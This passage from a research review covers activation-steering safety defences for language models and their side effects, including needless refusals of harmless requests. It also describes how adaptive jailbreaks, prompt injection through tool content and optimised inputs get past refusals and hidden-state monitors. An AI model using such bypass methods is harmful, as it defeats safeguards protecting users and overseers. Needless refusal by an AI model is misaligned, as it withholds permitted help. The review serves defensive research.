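The steering had to bring a concept into every answer, and the model was prompted to include it even if the result didn't answer the question. Some loss of relevance was therefore part of the task. A safety repair, by contrast, should change only the responses to harmful requests, and a slightly less fluent refusal does no harm.

One part of the evaluation is much closer to borrowing internal states, because the researchers applied vectors computed from English examples to the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows changes on the 0-to-2 scales, first for English and then for the average of the other four languages.

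| Model and method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| 2B, A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| 2B, difference-in-means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.08 → 1.08 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.03 |
| 9B, A-PSR | 1.41 → 1.42 | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.10 → 0.05 |
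| 9B, difference-in-means | 0.46 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.67 | 0.14 → 0.20 |

The difference-in-means vector worked at least as well in the other languages as in English, but it did more damage in them. On the smaller model, the losses of relevance and fluency were more than twice as large as in English. Most of the language repairs described earlier add vectors of this kind and check general ability with multiple-choice exams. They could cause similar losses that the exams would miss. None of the four languages is low-resource, so the test doesn't show how large the damage would be in Yoruba or Amharic.

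### Vectors that weaken refusal by accident

Developers also steer models for other reasons, such as changing their personality, and this can undo a safety repair. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, computed vectors for traits such as self-awareness, sycophancy and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They applied these vectors to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests. Depending on the vector, the rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. The largest changes came when the requests included a simple jailbreak, such as an instruction not to apologise or refuse. Without one, the rate typically changed by less than 15 points.

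A trait's meaning predicted its vector's effects poorly. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights made attacks less successful, but it also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. The self-awareness vector had the opposite effects. Cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. In five of the six models, it explained at least 85% of the variation in how strongly the vectors changed attack success under one of the jailbreaks, but in the smallest model it explained almost none.

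Li and colleagues then subtracted each vector's overlap with the refusal direction, as in the calculation above. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25%. Overlap with this single direction predicts the side effect well but accounts for only a small part of it. Vectors that overlap with this direction probably also overlap with other refusal directions, such as those Wollschläger and colleagues found. Later layers may also restore part of the removed component.

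#### Finding a better direction to remove

A follow-up by two members of the same group searches for the harmful component instead of assuming that it is the refusal direction. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, use gradient descent to find a unit direction b and correct the vector v to

v\* = v − (v · b) b

The search tries to restore the probability of words such as "cannot" in responses to harmful requests. It does so under two constraints: the corrected vector should have nearly the same intended effect as the original, and it should not make the model refuse more harmless requests. The search adjusts the weights of these constraints automatically as it runs. (The method's acronym, CAST, is the same as that of the conditional steering method in earlier sections, but the two are unrelated.)

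The table shows attack success rates in per cent, first the average over three behaviours and seven kinds of attack, then the worst case.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 / 43.5 | 9.0 / 20.6 | 1.5 / 4.7 |
| Original vector | 35.0 / 63.5 | 26.8 / 59.5 | 12.5 / 51.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 / 61.4 | 18.8 / 35.9 | 10.8 / 51.4 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 / 29.5 | 7.5 / 20.3 | 2.3 / 8.3 |

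The corrected vectors kept 88% to 113% of the intended effect on average, and they left both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. The method's objective rewards any increase in refusal words on harmful prompts, and removing a direction that only partly matches refusal can leave a vector that points slightly towards refusal.

Steering added few needless refusals, raising the rate on XSTest by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. Removing the constraints raised the rate sharply in one test on Llama. It was 1.8 points below the unsteered model's rate with both constraints, 13.2 points above it without the limit on needless refusals, and 50.4 points above it with neither constraint.

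Li and Kasneci fitted and tested the correction only on text prompts. It needs harmful prompts, harmless prompts and prompts that show the intended behaviour. To correct a borrowed vector for spoken requests or a new language, a developer would probably need all three kinds of prompt in that form, so borrowing the vector would save much less data collection.

### OPIUM: making a refusal vector more selective

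Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, try to correct refusal vectors themselves. They want a vector v that acts like the original refusal vector on harmful prompts and like no steering at all on harmless ones. Let z(x; v) be the last token's hidden state at a later layer when the model processes prompt x with the vector v added. With v_ref for the original refusal vector, they minimise

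‖z(x_harmful; v) − z(x_harmful; v_ref)‖² + λ‖z(x_harmless; v) − z(x_harmless; 0)‖²

The search starts from v_ref and keeps the vector's length fixed, while λ sets the balance between the two aims. The same vector is added to every state, but it can affect harmful and harmless prompts differently because later layers are nonlinear.

| Model | Harmless prompts fully answered (%) | Attack success (%) |
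|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3 | 32.5 |
| With refusal vector | 38.4 | 14.1 |
| With OPIUM | 61.3 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7 | 25.3 |
| With refusal vector | 39.0 | 15.3 |
| With OPIUM | 41.0 | 20.3 |

The harmless prompts come from FalseReject, a benchmark of requests that only look dangerous. On Qwen, OPIUM improved both figures compared with no steering, but it reduced attack success only about a quarter as much as the refusal vector did. The Llama result is less impressive because both figures are about halfway between those for no steering and those for the full refusal vector. Halving the vector's strength might have done as well, but the comparison doesn't include weaker versions of the original vector.

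The same procedure can protect safety when a developer steers for another purpose, though it has to be run again for every new vector. The unsteered model provides the safe reference on harmful prompts, and the original vector provides the reference for the intended effect. Aravindan and colleagues point out that this may fail when the purpose is to change the language of the response. The unsteered model refuses in English, so matching its hidden states on harmful prompts can push the vector back towards English. Borrowing hidden states from English inputs could cause the same problem. If the states for a Swahili request are made to match those for its English version, the model might refuse in English, which is safe but of little use to someone who reads only Swahili.

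### Needless refusals and lost coding ability

Some defences make models refuse more harmless requests even though their training contains no harmful ones. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, used Claude Opus 5 to write roughly 18,000 documents in which an AI handles difficult situations according to the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its models. A matching set followed a handbook on careful work that contained no ethical values. They trained a small add-on with each set and applied the difference between the two add-ons, which should cancel what the sets have in common, such as their format.

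One kind of add-on is a low-rank change to the weights. The other is a steering vector with a learned strength for each token:

h′ = h + α max(0, w · h + b) v

Here w, b and v are learned, and α is the overall strength. The researchers apply the difference by computing the vector each add-on would write and subtracting one from the other.

In the main tests, on Qwen3.5-4B, the repair raised refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 points, counting a partial refusal as half. An ordinary difference-in-means refusal vector caused a similar rise. The prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, which consist of harmless requests that sound risky, so the rise should be smaller on everyday requests.

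Scores on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell little or not at all. The add-ons lowered scores on BigCodeBench, a coding test, and on BFCL, which tests whether models call tools correctly. These losses varied between training runs and were smaller when the researchers applied the difference between two steering add-ons than when they used the one trained on the constitution alone.

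When Lowet and Kurzeja inserted long stretches of book text between a safety instruction and an attack, the instruction gradually lost its effect. With enough text, the model did worse than with no instruction at all. The add-ons and the refusal vector, despite their side effects, acted on every token and stayed effective. SteerScope used short prompts, so its result in favour of prompting may not hold for long conversations.

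#### What a stable MMLU score can hide

MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it can't detect garbled or repetitive text. Yang and colleagues, for example, compare the model's scores for the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

Small errors also accumulate in longer outputs. Suppose steering gives each token a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A one-letter answer is almost unaffected, but a 500-token program has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, chance of containing at least one error. Not every wrong token breaks a program, but mistakes are more likely to ruin code and tool calls than ordinary prose. This could explain part of the losses on BigCodeBench and BFCL.

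Faruna's results in Igala showed that a good exam score doesn't rule out needless refusals. Yang and colleagues ranked steering methods on each measure, and the ranking for needless refusals correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. Exam questions are also usually in English and clearly harmless. If a gate never turns steering on for them, the exam measures only the unsteered model.

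### Changes to unrelated facts

Steering can also change what a model states as fact. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) studied questions with more than one defensible answer, such as the nationality of someone with two passports. Models often answer these differently depending on the language of the question. Manev tried to steer Gemma 3 12B to answer English questions as it would if they were asked in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

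The steering vectors came from pairs of answers, one the model preferred in English and one it preferred in the other language. On new questions of the same kind, steering moved the answers closer to those in the other language in eight of nine comparisons. But it also affected answers about facts that needed no correction. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector worsened the answers for 182 ordinary subjects and improved them for 36, and the Spanish vector worsened them for 234 and improved them for 58.

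These counts compare how often the model gives each answer in repeated runs, so a worse count doesn't always mean the model said something false. They are also among the more extreme results, and Manev chose the layer and strength for performance on the disputed questions, not on ordinary facts. Safety repairs have the same weakness when their strength is tuned only on harmful requests.

Simply instructing the model to answer from the perspective of someone from the other country worked better overall. The instruction only slightly changed answers about ordinary facts, and it also worked on a separate set of questions about everyday culture. On those questions, the model chose the answer typical of the other country 86% of the time with the instruction, compared with 33% with steering, the same as with neither. The steering vectors had therefore not given the model a general Bulgarian or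 Spanish point of view, even though they changed many unrelated answers.

Manev tested only one model and studied cultural preferences rather than refusals. Still, the vectors show that an intervention can fail to generalise and also affect other knowledge.

### What gating can and cannot fix

When a gate is closed, the hidden state and the response don't change, so gating can only harm responses to inputs that open the gate. If the gate opens for a share f of harmless requests, and steering turns a share q of those into refusals, needless refusals rise by at most fq. With f = 2% and q = 90%, the rise is at most 1.8 percentage points.

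Because most requests are harmless, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the false-alarm rate f is low. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that the gate catches 90% of harmful requests. With f = 2%, the gate opens for about 20 harmless requests per 1,000 and 0.9 harmful ones, a ratio of roughly 22 to 1. Most people who notice the defence would then experience it through its effect on harmless requests. Mild steering that still lets the model answer these requests could be better than strong steering that stops slightly more attacks.

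Gating can't remove the overlap within the vector itself, so once the gate opens, the vector changes the response's language, tone or facts as much as it would without a gate. A gate also can't separate harmful and harmless inputs whose hidden states have merged. It is most likely to fail on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Lowet and Kurzeja's steering add-ons set their strength from the hidden state at every token, but they still increased needless refusals. MARS, which also has a gate, sharply lowered Qwen3.5's exam scores.

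Methods that protect a model's normal behavior may not cover the target inputs if they were fitted to ordinary text. AlphaSteer's null-space constraint, for instance, protects only states that resemble its harmless sample. In agents, a false alarm can also stop useful work without a visible refusal. Stronger steering, for example, stopped most of Mistral's tool use on harmless requests. A developer would notice this only by checking whether the agent still completes legitimate tasks.

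## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Someone who speaks Yoruba may ask a harmful question in it without trying to get around a defence. A determined attacker, however, can keep changing the wording, language or picture until something works, and one who knows the defence can look for inputs it handles badly. Making a model refuse as reliably in Yoruba as in English repairs an alignment gap, but it doesn't secure the model against such an attacker, because borrowing internal states can at best make target inputs as safe as source inputs, and attackers can get past refusals in plain English too.

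### Three kinds of test

Developers can test a defence on ordinary target inputs, such as plain harmful requests written in Swahili or sent with a photo. They can also test it on a fixed set of known attacks, whose creators usually didn't know about the defence. The hardest test is an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and develops attacks against the defended model.

Tests on ordinary inputs and known attacks measure how often the defence fails on those inputs, but an adaptive attacker can try others and needs only one that works. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested both kinds of attack on 100 harmful requests. Fixed prompts succeeded on 33 requests without a defence and 11 with it. An attacker allowed ten attempts succeeded on 72 and 48 respectively. The defence prevented about as many successes in both tests,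 but the defended model failed more than four times as often against the adaptive attacker. An attacker who never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 70 and 41, so most of the increase didn't depend on feedback.

A near-zero attack success rate on public benchmarks is weak evidence that a defence is secure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences with such rates are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had low attack success rates on fixed attacks. Part of that difference arises because the adaptive test used 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, while the fixed test used 420 cases.

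Fixed collections of attacks also go out of date. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that safety training had largely closed well-known gaps such as encoded text, while adaptive attacks that changed the context of a request worked far better. A repair for encoded text would add little security to such models.

### What a borrowed correction assumes

A defence that borrows internal states may depend on a measured shift, a direction, a gate and a chosen layer. Each relies on an assumption about the inputs the model will receive.

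In the two-coordinate example from the background section, a picture moves harmful requests from (4, 0) to (1, 2), and adding (3, −2) moves them back. Suppose a new kind of input moves them to (−2, 1) instead. The same correction, measured on the original pictures, is too small for this input. It moves the requests only to (1, −1), where the first coordinate is below the refusal threshold of 2, so the model answers.

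The borrowed direction must also control refusal for the new input, the harm must be visible at the chosen layer, and later layers must preserve the edit. These conditions can fail without an attacker. For example, many harmful Amharic prompts passed the gate of Aziz and colleagues and received the steering vector, but Qwen still didn't refuse them.

Gates are just as sensitive to the inputs used to fit them. When Aziz and colleagues applied their classifier for Llama to two other benchmarks without recalibrating it, its balanced accuracy was 0.653 on MultiJail and 0.560 on IndoSafety, where guessing gives 0.5. One calibration example raised these scores to 0.765 and 0.713. A developer can collect such examples for a known language, but not for a kind of input that an attacker hasn't used yet.

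Retraining the gate on each new failure may not be enough either. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) found that monitors of hidden states caught most ordinary jailbreaks, but that optimised inputs could pass them even after repeated retraining.

### Which defences faced an adaptive attacker?

Most evidence for the borrowing methods in this report comes from ordinary target inputs or known attacks. This includes the main results for CMRM, ShiftDC, SARSteer, AlphaSteer and MARS. Aziz and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee robustness to adversarial prompts and describe such interventions as diagnostics rather than safeguards for closed models.

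#### TERM and the choice of known attacks

Dang and colleagues compared TERM with other defences, using the same attack prompts for every defence on a given model. The table shows the average percentage of attacks each defence stopped across seven kinds of attack, then the percentage for the kind it stopped least often.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 / 0 | 41 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
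| CAST | 63 / 0 | 42 / 0 | 34 / 0 |
| InferAligner | 72 / 0 | 66 / 0 | 71 / 24 |
| Surgical | 76 / 10 | 40 / 0 | 79 / 14 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 77 / 44 | 70 / 3 | 42 / 0 |
| AdaSteer | 92 / 82 | 92 / 78 | 86 / 75 |
| TERM | 97 / 89 | 98 / 96 | 89 / 83 |

The average is a poor guide to security because an attacker can choose the kind of attack. On Qwen, an attacker who picked the best of these seven would defeat four of the steering defences almost every time. TERM and AdaSteer do much better against their strongest attack. But the prompts weren't adapted to either defence, and Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

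TERM also made some known attacks succeed that the undefended model had blocked. Of 650 attack prompts given to Qwen3-14B, about 103 went from successful to blocked and about 56 from blocked to successful. Changes in both directions occurred on all five models in this test. Errors by the judge could account for some of them, but an attacker would benefit from any that are real. (Steering for unrelated purposes can also raise attack success, as the trait vectors in the previous section did.)

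#### ASTRA: similar fixed results, different adaptive ones

ASTRA defends vision-language models against pictures altered to make them answer harmful requests. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, compute its steering vector v from altered pictures, so it doesn't borrow safety from text. But like MARS, it uses a re-centred hidden state, a one-sided gate and a single layer:

h′ = h − α max(0, cos(h − h₀, v) ‖h‖) v̂

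Here h₀ is an average state for ordinary pictures, and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The vector v points towards harmful answers, and ASTRA subtracts it at each generated token whose re-centred state has a positive component in that direction.

In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the model's weights, v, h₀ and the strength α, and prepared 30 pictures specifically for the defended model. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over four limits on how much the attacker could alter a picture.

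| Model | No defence | ASTRA, fixed pictures | ASTRA, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 48.6 | 11.7 | 18.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 54.3 | 10.4 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.5 | 11.2 | 61.6 |

ASTRA looks equally good on all three models when the pictures are fixed. Against the adaptive attacker, it kept most of its benefit on MiniGPT-4, about half on LLaVA and only a sixth on Qwen2-VL. Wang, Wang and Zhang conclude that ASTRA still gives robust protection in most cases, but this overstates how well it protected Qwen2-VL on this test. ASTRA did better on a separate test of toxic language, where Qwen2-VL's responses to the adaptive attacker had an average toxicity score of 17%, compared with 53% without the defence.

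ASTRA measures everything from a hidden state that the image has already influenced, which may be a weakness. The image correction of Wei, Li and colleagues instead takes one coordinate from a run on the text alone, which the image can't affect. But this protects only that one coordinate at each corrected layer, and it helps little when the text itself hides the harm.

#### CounterSteer: attackers with different knowledge

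Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, carried out the most thorough adaptive evaluation of steering among these studies. The defence is for agents that read untrusted content, such as an email with hidden instructions. It finds a direction that separates cases where the model follows such instructions from cases where it resists them, and subtracts it from every token that a tool returns:

h′ = ‖h‖ (h − ασd̂) / ‖h − ασd̂‖

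Here d̂ is the direction, σ is the spread of scores along it, and α is the strength. The division restores the hidden state's original length. An attacker has no gate to deceive, but the fixed strength still limits the defence, and some blandly worded instructions get past it.

Russinovich tested attackers who saw only the agent's outputs, attackers who rebuilt the defence from its published recipe, and attackers who had the defence's exact vector. On an agent benchmark, the defence cut an adaptive attack's success rate from 67% to 17.5% on one model and from 73% to 18.8% on another. Attackers with the exact vector succeeded in at most 2 of 52 cases. However, a search that used only the agent's outputs succeeded in 3 of 18 development cases, a higher share. The cases differ, so the comparison is imprecise, but a low success rate for the best-informed attackers doesn't set an upper limit for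 other attackers.

CounterSteer works less well when an attacker changes a detail within a legitimate tool call, such as the recipient of a message. The model seems to set such details while writing the call, after the point where the defence acts. Steering at that later point didn't solve the problem.

#### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment close to borrowing in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They took attack prompts that had succeeded on three text models and reset each prompt's score along the refusal direction to the average for the plain versions of the requests. The attacks then succeeded far less often. However, they had been created for models without the correction, so the experiment did not test attackers who adapt to it.

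The proposed defence, ReFAT, changes the model's weights. During training, it often removes the refusal direction from the hidden states of harmful requests and still trains the model to refuse them, so that refusal depends less on that one direction. The model then runs without steering at inference time.

Yu and colleagues tested an attack in which someone with access to the model's internals removes the direction after training. The attack produced harmful answers 53.3% of the time on the original Llama-3-8B, 50.8% after ordinary refusal training on the same data, and 10.4% after ReFAT. ReFAT lowered the rate from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. It also reduced the success of two automated attacks that search for effective prompts. On Mistral, for example, their success rates fell from 63.5% to 16.6% and from 69.7% to 21.8%.

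Several of the remaining failures occurred when the model answered in another language or in informal English, neither of which appeared in the instructions used to compute the refusal direction. Even a defence trained against attacks can therefore have an alignment gap that attackers can exploit.

### Why a repair can still be worthwhile

Many harmful requests are undisguised. The gate of Aziz and colleagues, for example, made models refuse more of these requests in low-resource languages. Speakers of those languages benefit even if a skilled attacker can still get an answer. The gate also makes translating a request, one of the easiest ways around safety training, less effective.

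This kind of repair can also be one layer of a larger defence. The layered defence in the ten-attempt test still lowered adaptive attack success by 29.3 percentage points in the main results. Layers help most when they fail on different requests. In the same study, 73% of the requests that succeeded against one input defence also succeeded against another, so combining those two would help less than expected from their separate results. A borrowed refusal direction may fail on the same requests as the model's own refusals, because both depend on similar internal signals. A check on the finished answer, or a fixed limit on what a tool may do, could be a better second layer than another steering vector.

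### What would support a security claim

A security claim should first state what the attacker knows, which parts of the input they control and how many attempts they get. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of defences that read hidden states, assumes the attacker knows the model's weights and the defence's directions, layers and thresholds. That is a sensible worst case for an open model with a published defence. But an attacker who also runs the model can switch steering off, so a security claim can only cover systems that someone else runs.

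Researchers should then run several kinds of attack against the defended model, including attacks by skilled people, and attack the undefended model the same number of times. They should report the strongest attack as well as the average. *The Attacker Moves Second* points out that passing automated attacks is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

A test should give the defence only the information it would have in use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows how much this can matter. The attack, prompts, defence and judge stayed the same, but the text that filled one internal slot varied. Depending on that text, a guardrail's benefit was significant in three of four settings or in none. The equivalent mistake in testing borrowing would be to supply a perfect English translation or chat version of each request, as a benchmark can. In a deployed system, the defence would have to produce the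 translation or chat version itself from whatever the attacker sent.

The same settings must also pass tests on harmless inputs. Russinovich rejects any configuration that prevents attacks by making the agent stop acting, and the red-team study found that much of Fable 5's apparent advantage against adaptive attacks came from declining to engage. A repair for a particular language must be tested on harmless requests in that language. None of the adaptive tests described here examined a refusal direction taken from English and applied in a low-resource language, so there is no direct evidence that those repairs are secure.
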